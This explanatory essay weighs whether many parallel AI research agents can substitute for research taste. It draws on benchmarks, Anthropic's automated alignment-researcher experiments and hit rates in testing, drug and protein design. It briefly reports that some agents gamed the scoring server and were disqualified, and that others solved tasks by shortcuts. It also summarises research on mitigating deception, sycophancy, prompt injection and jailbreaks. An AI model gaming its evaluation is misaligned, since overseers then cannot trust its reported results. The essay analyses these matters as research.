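# Whether massive parallel exploration can substitute for research taste

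## What research taste is and why breadth might replace it

Research taste is skill at judging, before the results are in, which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers need it because they can think of far more experiments than they can run, and because the worth of an idea often becomes clear only months or years later. AI systems can now run many experiments on their own at low cost. If a laboratory can try a hundred directions at once and keep whatever works, the ability to pick the good ones in advance may matter much less. Breadth, the number of different directions or candidates a searcher tries, would then substitute for taste.

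The idea of scientific taste predates AI. The pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), compared it to the way practised writers usually sense that a sentence is right without analysing its grammar. He thought a similar feel guides scientists toward fruitful subjects and good clues when they have few facts to go on. More recently, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, divided taste into a strategic part, which is choosing a problem, and a tactical part, which is working out how to solve it. Skill in one does not guarantee skill in the other. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest AI models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

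*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design and interpret experiments, gives an example of the tactical part. Its sample task starts with about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages. The researcher must select 500 million of them so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts clean text with as little error as possible. Suppose the researcher suspects that removing spam will help. A good first experiment is to train the model several times on unfiltered text, changing only the random order of the pages, to measure how much the error varies by chance. The next is to remove only the spam. A bad experiment would be to remove the spam, enlarge the share of Zulu and raise the learning rate at once. If the error then fell slightly, the researcher couldn't tell which change caused the drop, or whether any of them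 did.

Real researchers differ in this way. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between runs, and later dismissed any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### How an AI research agent works

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes. The software gives the model a description of the task and a list of permitted actions, such as writing a file, running a program or searching the web. The model writes an action, the software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model uses the longer text to write its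 next action. An agent can repeat this loop for hours or days, writing the code for an experiment, fixing errors, analyzing the measurements and choosing a follow-up experiment.

In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) reports that he gave a Google model a basic description of some experiments and pointed it to the documentation. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes, for less than a dollar. He or a student would have needed a day or two.

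TasteVal splits the agent in two to separate judgement from programming. One model, the Researcher, describes experiments in plain language, and another, the Coder, implements them and reports the measurements. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first requests a baseline with an equal share of text for each language, no filtering, and default training settings, along with a report of the error in each language. The Coder assembles the text and trains the model, and the Researcher uses the report to choose the next experiment.

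Other agents cover more of the process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, tests them, writes the manuscript and reviews its own work. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop, though that workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions. In the companies that build these models, agents mostly work under direction. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the intern carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, and people still set the priorities.

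### The five steps of trying and selecting

Research by trial and selection follows the same five steps whether people or agents do the work. The first is to propose candidates, such as filtering out the spam, repeating the rare languages, or putting the cleanest pages last. The second is to run them, which uses machine time. Third, a scorer ranks the results. The scorer can be a metric, a test, a proof checker, another model or a person; in the text-selection task it is a script that computes the prediction error. Fourth, someone has to choose which result to keep. The fifth step is to move people and machines toward the directions that did well, and then the cycle starts again.

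Taste can save work at each of these points. A researcher with taste proposes fewer hopeless candidates, skips runs whose outcomes she can already predict, distrusts scores that look too good, and has some sense of when a failing direction deserves another month. Breadth means proposing and running more candidates, so it acts most directly on the first two steps. How much it helps after that depends heavily on the scorer.

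### The case for breadth

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the boldest recent case that breadth might replace taste. The post reports an experiment in which nine parallel agents outscored two human researchers on one AI safety problem. It describes taste as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work, and suggests that enough ideas might make up for a lack of it. Agents that run many experiments very cheaply could "brute force" their way to what a high-taste researcher would have found, and might also succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned.

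Part of the argument is about how much human labor each project takes. Raffel observes that when a project took a year of someone's life, the researcher understandably tried to publish whatever came out of it. If agents do most of the labor, a group can explore more ideas in parallel and wait to publish until it finds the one that matters.

Intuition about ideas is also often wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. Experts also disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate research proposals, and their initial preferences between two proposals agreed only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This is weaker evidence against taste than it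 looks, because the two proposals in each comparison came from the same model answering the same question and may have differed little in quality. Agreement rose to 77 percent on a filtered set of pairs where a confident rater saw a large gap in quality. Nobody carried the proposals out, so the study can't show who was right.

Advocates of breadth would reply that researchers don't need to settle such disagreements in advance if they can judge the proposals by their results. Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" when an agreed automatic measure can score progress on it. A laboratory working on such a problem can run both proposals and compare the scores.

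Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extends the argument to AI development as a whole. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, progress depends mainly on how fast a lab can run experiments and how many it can run at once, so AI would speed up research even if it never developed good taste.

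The idea that breadth might replace research taste goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's examples, which include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build human understanding of the subject into their programs, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computing power became cheaper. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because people like to see their own understanding at work in the machine.

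Sutton's essay supports the case for breadth only indirectly. He was writing about what goes into an AI system, not about how to choose research projects, and somebody still had to judge that search and learning were worth years of work. His argument also depends on computation growing over time. He grants that if the available computation stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A laboratory deciding what to run this week is in roughly that position, because the computation it can use is mostly fixed.

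### The case for taste

Defenders of taste start from the number of possible experiments. The training script in TasteVal's sample task has ten adjustable settings. Allowing just three values for each gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes a run, a single chip would need more than a year to try them all, and the task allows 40 hours. That count excludes the choice of web pages, which is what the task is about. A hundred times as many chips would cover the settings but almost none of the possible selections of text. Any workable search must skip nearly all the options, so it requires some basis for choosing which to try.

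Experiments also use computing power, which stays scarce when labor is cheap. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure taste as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher with twice the taste needs half the experimental machine time to reach the same score. They count time on one chip running one experiment at a time, and they warn that parallel machines are no substitute for it. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only adds experiments to each round, which doesn't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

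Finally, someone must choose the problem and the measure of success. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose both. The choice matters because a search optimizes whatever measure it is given. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation research, autonomous research loops tend to slide into small refinements of the metric and stop testing the hypotheses that motivated the experiments.

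Some results suggest that AI may acquire taste. The best model on TasteVal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), on problems that people had already picked. Anthropic also asked its models to suggest the next step at 129 moments from real research sessions. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time, although Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments where the researcher had taken a detour. AI acquiring taste would be different from taste becoming unnecessary, and a laboratory with good machine judgement could well need fewer attempts.

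### Three claims under one name

People who say breadth can replace taste may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may be that breadth replaces taste in proposing ideas. On this "brute force" view, if you generate enough candidates, the good ones will be among them. This fails if the generator keeps producing the same kind of idea, or never produces the kinds that include the good ones. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with the papers those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18 percent of the rate at which the papers matched one another. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the match rate levelled off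 well below the human level. A proposal that matches no human paper could be a good idea that everyone missed, but expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each text rated the unmatched proposals worst. The study only tested proposals, though, and experiments might have shown that some of the weak-looking ones were good.

Or they may mean that breadth replaces taste in choosing which ideas to fund. A laboratory can skip that choice only if it has the resources to test every candidate, at least on a small scale. Wen and colleagues could come close to this because they picked models small enough to train in under two hours per run. Someone still has to decide beforehand whether to pursue an idea that shows its value only in a very large training run or a ten-year clinical trial, and Baig and colleagues note that a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time and resources.

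The remaining claim is that breadth replaces judgement about whether an improvement is real, whether it will hold elsewhere, and whether it was worth having. Some definitions of taste, including TasteVal's, cover this judgement, but it is a separate skill because it applies only once there are results. Breadth by itself has least to offer here, because every additional attempt produces another result to judge. Anthropic doesn't make this claim. In the post that proposes brute force for finding ideas, it also expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move to evaluation, and Wen and colleagues leave the design of those evaluations to people.

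## The 2026 experiment in which nine parallel agents outscored two researchers

Anthropic's suggestion that enough ideas might make up for a lack of taste came from a single experiment it published in April 2026. The agents beat the human score by a wide margin. It is harder to say whether breadth explains the difference, because the agents and the researchers differed in more than the number of things they tried.

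### Weak-to-strong supervision

Developers train AI models partly by having people judge the models' answers, and this will work less well if models come to know much more than their judges. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem. A weak model stands in for the human judge and labels training examples, making many mistakes. The researcher has to train a stronger model without the correct labels, and tries to make it perform as well as if it had learned from them.

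In the main task, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the model had to pick the better one. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the strong student had 4 billion. The score was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of the pairs right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student at 64.6 percent has a PGR of 0.23 and a student at 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but 0.23 is the researchers' actual score and 0.97 is the agents'.

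### How the two sides worked

Two researchers who co-wrote the study set the human score by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training on the weak labels unchanged, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing out the strong model's own answers without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23.

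The other side was nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace with helper code for training models and the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for one another. They exchanged no direct messages, according to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which took an agent's predictions and returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

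The agents found several quite different methods that worked well. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the half whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model represents the texts. Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, with scores between 0.62 and 0.93. They chose these examples, so the range doesn't show how often the agents succeeded, but good solutions to this problem were evidently not very rare, which favors trying many things.

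### Starting directions, workflows and ready-made ideas

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. They pointed one toward interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another toward reweighting the training data. They also ran nine agents without assigned directions, and these soon settled on similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

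To track this, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model sort every idea into eleven families of method. They measured how evenly the agents spread across the families using Shannon entropy, which is zero when all nine agents work in the same family and about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, but not in the team that had them.

Even so, the team without directions scored a PGR a little below 0.69, almost three times the human score. Much of the agents' lead therefore didn't depend on covering many directions. The gap of about 0.3 between the two teams is evidence that spread matters, since agents add less when they repeat one another's ideas. But the spread came from a short list of directions that people supplied, and Wen and colleagues report only one team of nine under each condition.

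Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. During development, the researchers tried a fixed workflow in which the agent proposed ideas, wrote a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick check, trained the model in full and analyzed the results. Agents did better without it. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow had to go on to full training anyway, whereas agents without it first tested the assumption with a small experiment.

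The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which is close to pure brute force. This did much worse than letting the agents come up with ideas as they went. The pool leaned heavily toward a few directions, again including self-training. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them used computing time that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad signs. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm either finding at full scale. If both findings hold, what the agents learned between attempts mattered a great deal, and a long list of ideas was a poor substitute for it.

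### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods from the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to math problems and to coding problems were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. On math, Anthropic reports, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94. On coding it reached only 0.47, which was still about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on math but hurt performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which are much weaker for code.

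Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and got no significant improvement. Its two accounts differ on which method this was. In the news post, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and say it estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then corrects the labels. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well short of 0.97. The technical account is more specific and probably right. If so, the production trial provides little evidence about the best method.

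The gain in production was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, so better engineering might have made the idea work. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

### Whether volume made up for taste

The agents' score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Researchers normally use a test set once, to check a method they have already chosen. Here the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and use the scores to guide their next attempts, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, turned the test set into a validation set. The best of many scores on the same questions tends to overstate how good the method is. Some agents gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught doing this. Still, the method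 also scored 0.94 on math, which would be unlikely if it had only been fitted to the chat questions.

A more serious objection is that the humans ran far fewer experiments. Neither post gives a count, but two people working ten hours a day for a week would put in 140 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The humans also spent their time tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The data don't rule out that the same two people would have done as well or better with the same number of runs.

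Anthropic could fairly reply that running more experiments is the whole idea, which is a good answer for a laboratory deciding how to spend $18,000. But it doesn't establish that volume compensated for poor taste, because nobody measured either side's taste. A direct test would compare skilled researchers and agents on the same number of runs, then measure how many extra runs the weaker side needed to catch up.

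The agents probably also had the kind of taste that matters here. Testing an assumption with little compute before running full training takes the kind of tactical judgement that good researchers have, and the agents used such tests to decide which ideas to train in full.

People also supplied a good deal of judgement. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The researchers then had to make the score hard to cheat. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. They kept the math and coding tasks out of the main search because agents had found ways to solve them without using the weak teacher.

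Anthropic's news post credits the "sheer volume of ideas", but the technical post makes a more careful claim. Wen and colleagues write there that, if results are all that define taste, it's debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Their comparison fits diversity better than volume, because two teams of equal size got very different scores, and the one that spread out more did better.

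### The August follow-up on ten alignment failures

The follow-up dealt with several of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a text the model processes). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that other agents had prepared. An agent then wrote up a training method, had a monitoring model approve the code, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score to a shared leaderboard.

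Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's result on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark.

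The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on exploiting flawed goals. They also worked on tests the agents couldn't optimize for. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behavior in almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke a second model and a judge rates the worst thing the second model does.

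The appendices to the web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show that measured instruction-following fell in all ten cases after the fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic reports in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but these methods passed the capability check because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

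How well a method transferred depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. They repeated the test with three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, and again almost none of the gain carried over. Hundreds of attempts had produced methods that worked mainly on the benchmark used to score them. Arcadia Impact, which runs similar teams of Claude agents, reports in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that in its most successful run, the agents maxed out the official metric immediately and then devised harder tests themselves.

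In the August study's larger human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

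The deception results look more favorable to human taste than the headline result. Six human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, against 85 percent for the agents' best methods across several runs. Yet Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 percent. That proposal and the agents' winning method share a core mechanism: both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure. So one of six untested proposals contained the central idea, while the agents found their winner in a run of 163 methods. Both sides drew on published work, so neither had to be very original.

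Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Thirty runs that each began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty that began without one. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents a different human idea, much as the April experiment had assigned different directions. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. The model, the problems and the shared literature survey had all changed since April, so it's hard to say why different starting points helped in that experiment but not in this one.

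The August agents mostly tried many variations on a narrow range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, and across the ten failures the teams that explored more widely didn't score higher. This worked because earlier researchers had already found families of methods worth refining. In one ablation, agents without internet access closed 20.7 percent of the gap without a literature survey and 29.4 percent with one, although each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

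Additional attempts also produced smaller and smaller gains. The teams reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run. When Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, the mid-ranked prompt-injection method improved results by 6.2 points on Petri's ten-point scale, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the winner did no better in the audit than the mid-ranked method. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed.

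## How many attempts a success takes

The agents in Anthropic's August study made most of their progress in the first quarter of a run. Searches by trial and selection often slow down like this, and simple probability explains why. It can also be used to calculate how many extra attempts make up for the worse ideas that come with less taste. The calculations here assume that the scorer never errs and the attempts are independent. Both assumptions make breadth look more effective than it is, because noisy scores and overlapping attempts each increase the number of attempts a search needs.

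### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the hit rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With a hit rate of 1 percent, 100 attempts give only a 63 percent chance of at least one success. For a 95 percent chance, the probability that all N attempts fail, which is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> at a hit rate of p, has to fall to 0.05. This takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, or roughly 3/p. That is 59 attempts at a hit rate of 5 percent, 299 at 1 percent and 2,995 at 0.1 percent.

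A laboratory that doubles its hit rate therefore needs about half as many attempts, whether the improvement comes from better taste or from fewer bugs. If the hit rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. The 3/p rule also works in reverse, so when 300 attempts in a row fail, the hit rate is probably below 1 percent.

### How good the best attempt gets

Many searches have no fixed line between success and failure. The searcher makes N attempts and keeps the best one, a method known as best-of-N. How good the best attempt is depends on how quality varies among the attempts. A reasonable estimate of its quality is the level that one attempt in N exceeds on average.

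If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that an attempt beats the average by more than x shrinks roughly like e<sup>−x²/2σ²</sup> for large x. Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = σ√(2 ln N), which is approximately how far the best of N attempts beats the average. It grows very slowly with N.

Quality may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the worst idea has a quality of 1, the chance that an attempt exceeds x is x<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = N<sup>1/α</sup>.

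| Attempts | Best attempt, normal quality (standard deviations above average) | Best attempt, Pareto quality with α = 2 (multiple of the worst idea) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 |

The normal column gives exact averages, which are about half a standard deviation below the formula's values. A hundredfold increase in attempts, from 100 to 10,000, improves the best result by only 1.3 standard deviations if quality is normally distributed, but makes it ten times as good if quality follows the heavy-tailed distribution.

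### How many attempts taste is worth

Suppose the quality of two researchers' ideas is normally distributed with the same spread, but her ideas are one standard deviation better on average than his. If an idea succeeds only when it is at least three standard deviations above his average, 0.135 percent of his ideas succeed. That threshold is two standard deviations above her average, so 2.28 percent of her ideas succeed. He therefore needs about 17 times as many attempts as she does.

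At a bar of four standard deviations, the ratio rises to 43. For a 95 percent chance of success, he needs about 94,600 attempts and she about 2,200. At two standard deviations, the ratio is only 7. The normal curve thins out faster the further out you go, so the same advantage in taste is worth more attempts when the bar is higher.

With a Pareto tail, the ratio doesn't depend on the bar. Suppose her taste doubles the quality of every idea. Her chance of exceeding x is then his chance of exceeding x/2, which is (x/2)<sup>−α</sup>, or 2<sup>α</sup> times his chance of exceeding x. When α is 2, he can match her with four times as many attempts. The 4 and the 17 aren't comparable because a doubling and a standard deviation are different-sized advantages. But at the highest bars, more attempts can make up for less taste only if the tail is heavy.

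This assumes that taste doesn't affect how much the quality of a researcher's ideas varies, but it may. Some researchers get a better average by avoiding anything strange. Suppose a researcher with more taste has ideas that are one standard deviation better on average than a colleague's but vary only half as much. If success requires an idea two standard deviations above the colleague's average, both need the same number of attempts. If it requires three, the researcher with more taste needs 43 times as many. Anthropic's suggestion that agents might succeed in directions a high-taste researcher would have abandoned is most plausible in a case like this.

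### When breadth is a good bargain

If a fraction p of attempts succeed, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p, and judgement that multiplies the hit rate p by 17 saves about 94 percent of that. With a hit rate of 1 percent and experiments at $10 each, a success costs $1,000 and the judgement saves about $940, which a laboratory might reasonably decide is not worth the trouble. At $10,000 an experiment, the same judgement saves about $940,000 per success.

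Trying many ideas is therefore worthwhile when each attempt takes few resources and the success rate isn't tiny. It is even more worthwhile when the bar for success is modest or the distribution of results has a heavy tail. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *DeepScientist* after their AI system had run about 1,100 experiments. They recommend massive trial and error for tasks with rapid feedback. For training large models from scratch or synthesizing drugs, they think the low success rate makes this approach impractical and that people should still lead on ideas.

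### Hit rates in online testing and medicine

Large internet companies do something close to brute-force research when they run A/B tests, in which they show a changed version of a page to randomly chosen users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that about 70 percent of promising ideas fail to improve the metric they target, and that 80 to 90 percent fail in systems that are already well optimized. These percentages cover only ideas that somebody thought worth building and testing.

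At a hit rate of 10 percent, 29 tests give a 95 percent chance of at least one improvement, and a company that can test continually can easily run that many. The same paper reports no strong correlation between the effort of coding an idea and its value, and mentions small changes to Google's color scheme that were worth over $200 million a year. Payoffs like that suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, where trying many ideas works best.

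Some apparent hits are luck, however. In simulations where 80 percent of changes had no effect, *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) found that up to half of the "discoveries" were false if the analyst did not correct for running many tests.

Drug candidates that enter human trials succeed at a similar rate. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis of 7,455 development programs between 2006 and 2015, which estimated that a drug starting Phase I, the first stage of human trials, had a 9.6 percent chance of approval. The analysts multiplied together the success rates of the three trial phases and the final regulatory review, rather than following each drug from beginning to end. Phase II had the lowest success rate, with 30.7 percent of candidates moving on to Phase III.

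In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed published figures going back to the 1960s and found that 80 to 91 percent of drug candidates entering Phase I never reached the market. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing, and the team uses these failures to argue for alternatives, but the range is consistent with the industry's own figure.

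By the same formula, a 95 percent chance of one drug approval requires about 30 candidates, almost the same number as for web pages, but drugs cost far more to develop. Filipova and colleagues estimate that developing one successful drug takes more than 13 years and costs up to $6 billion, with roughly 75 percent of research costs going to failures.

### AI systems that count their failures

*DeepScientist* is unusually informative because Weng and colleagues counted the ideas at every stage. They gave the system the best published method for each of three machine-learning tasks and asked it to find a better one. The system proposed ideas, and a language model rated each from 0 to 100 on likely usefulness, quality, and how much the system might learn by exploring it. A formula combined the ratings to choose which ideas to run. An idea succeeded if it beat the published method.

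| Task | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Successes | Hit rate among tested ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding which agent made a team fail | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Speeding up a language model | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

The successes weren't fully independent. In text detection, the system wrote up three winning methods, and the later ones built on the first.

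Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, without the selection step. They report a success rate of effectively zero and conclude that selection is essential, but only the failure-finding task gives clear evidence for this. On that task, 100 ideas with a hit rate of 6.1 percent would almost never all fail. On text detection, 100 ideas with a hit rate of 1.2 percent would all fail 31 percent of the time, even if selection made no difference. For speeding up a language model, the chance that all 100 would fail is 53 percent.

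Experts who examined 300 failed trials found that about 60 percent had stopped early because of implementation errors. If that sample is typical, only about 450 of the 1,108 tested ideas were properly tested, and the success rate among those was nearly 5 percent. Better programming might have more than doubled the number of successes without any improvement in taste. The system ran on models from 2025, and AI models have since become much better at programming.

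Reported success rates for other systems are of the same order. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes trying about ten ideas to get one that worked for each published paper the system started from. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports a pilot in which a system generated and ran 100 ideas with no human input. Two produced candidate discoveries that passed an internal review. After the pilot, the developers had people pick the more promising ideas before running them.

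### Hit rates in protein design

Some of the best recent data come from AI-designed proteins, which laboratories have tested in large numbers. The usual task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports evidence of binding on all five targets it tried. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), says that 35 of 322 designs from GPT-6.2 bound, or 10.9 percent. Those 322 had already been filtered, because the specialized models that supplied amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes also helped choose which designs to test.

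*GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) reports that 18 of the 35 hits were on one target and only one was on another. GPT-6.2 did far better when it redesigned the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that already worked. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 (70 percent) bound.

Other systems have higher reported success rates for new binders. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19 percent, according to 凤凰网. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models* (2026) gives 36 to 88 percent for the research institute Biohub's small binders. We can't rank the systems by these figures, because the groups chose different targets and some targets are much easier than others.

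In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models ran whole design campaigns and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Across 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound. The rate varied widely by target, from 72 of 90 on one to 0 of 90 on another.

The simple formula doesn't account for this variation. In the three main campaigns, 44 percent of the designs ranked in the top five bound their target. If every design had the same independent 44 percent chance, about 94 percent of the top-five lists would include at least one binder. Only 27 of 41, or 66 percent, did. The hits were concentrated on easy targets, where one was enough, while the hard targets had none. An average hit rate across many problems therefore makes breadth look more reliable than it is.

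The hit rate in the study also depends heavily on the standard for success. Researchers measure binding strength by the concentration at which a binder occupies half of the binding sites, so a lower concentration means stronger binding. In the study, 194 designs bound below 100 nanomolar, 90 below 10 and 42 below 1. Counting only the designs that bound below 1 nanomolar, instead of all that bound, cuts the hit rate from 27 percent to 3 percent. By the simple formula, a 95 percent chance of at least one success then takes 93 designs instead of 10.

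Early campaigns to find binders screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs in the laboratory, while recent methods need tens or hundreds. Much of the search now happens on computers, where each attempt costs far less. Claude had to generate at least 350 candidate shapes for each target. Software that predicts how two proteins fit together scored them before the laboratory made any, partly substituting for research taste.

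### Why published hit rates mislead

Groups with a success are more likely to publish, and this alone can greatly inflate published hit rates. If 100 laboratories each try 20 ideas with a true hit rate of 1 percent, about 18 of them will have at least one success. If only those 18 publish, and they report every attempt, the average published hit rate will be 5.5 percent. Anyone using that figure to plan a search would allow for far too few attempts.

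In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) worried about this kind of selection in medicine. Earlier estimates came from relatively small databases curated by the drug industry, so they built a sample of more than 21,000 compounds. Weng and colleagues similarly warn that the papers developers release from their AI scientists may be the best ones.

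Shanehsazzadeh avoids most of this problem by reporting every delivered design, including those from failed campaigns, except for 120 designs whose target clumped together in the test and gave no usable measurements. The count also leaves out the trial campaigns that Anthropic used to refine its instructions, which is normal for a study of a finished method.

A low bar can also inflate a hit rate. *DeepQuest* (2026) describes a system for Alzheimer's research with a "scientific finding rate" of 95 percent (40 of 42 tasks). The rate counts candidate discoveries, extensions of earlier findings, and rediscoveries, though none of the 40 was a rediscovery. General-purpose coding agents scored 76 and 79 percent on the same hypotheses. Since ordinary agents score this high, the rate probably includes results that most scientists wouldn't call discoveries.

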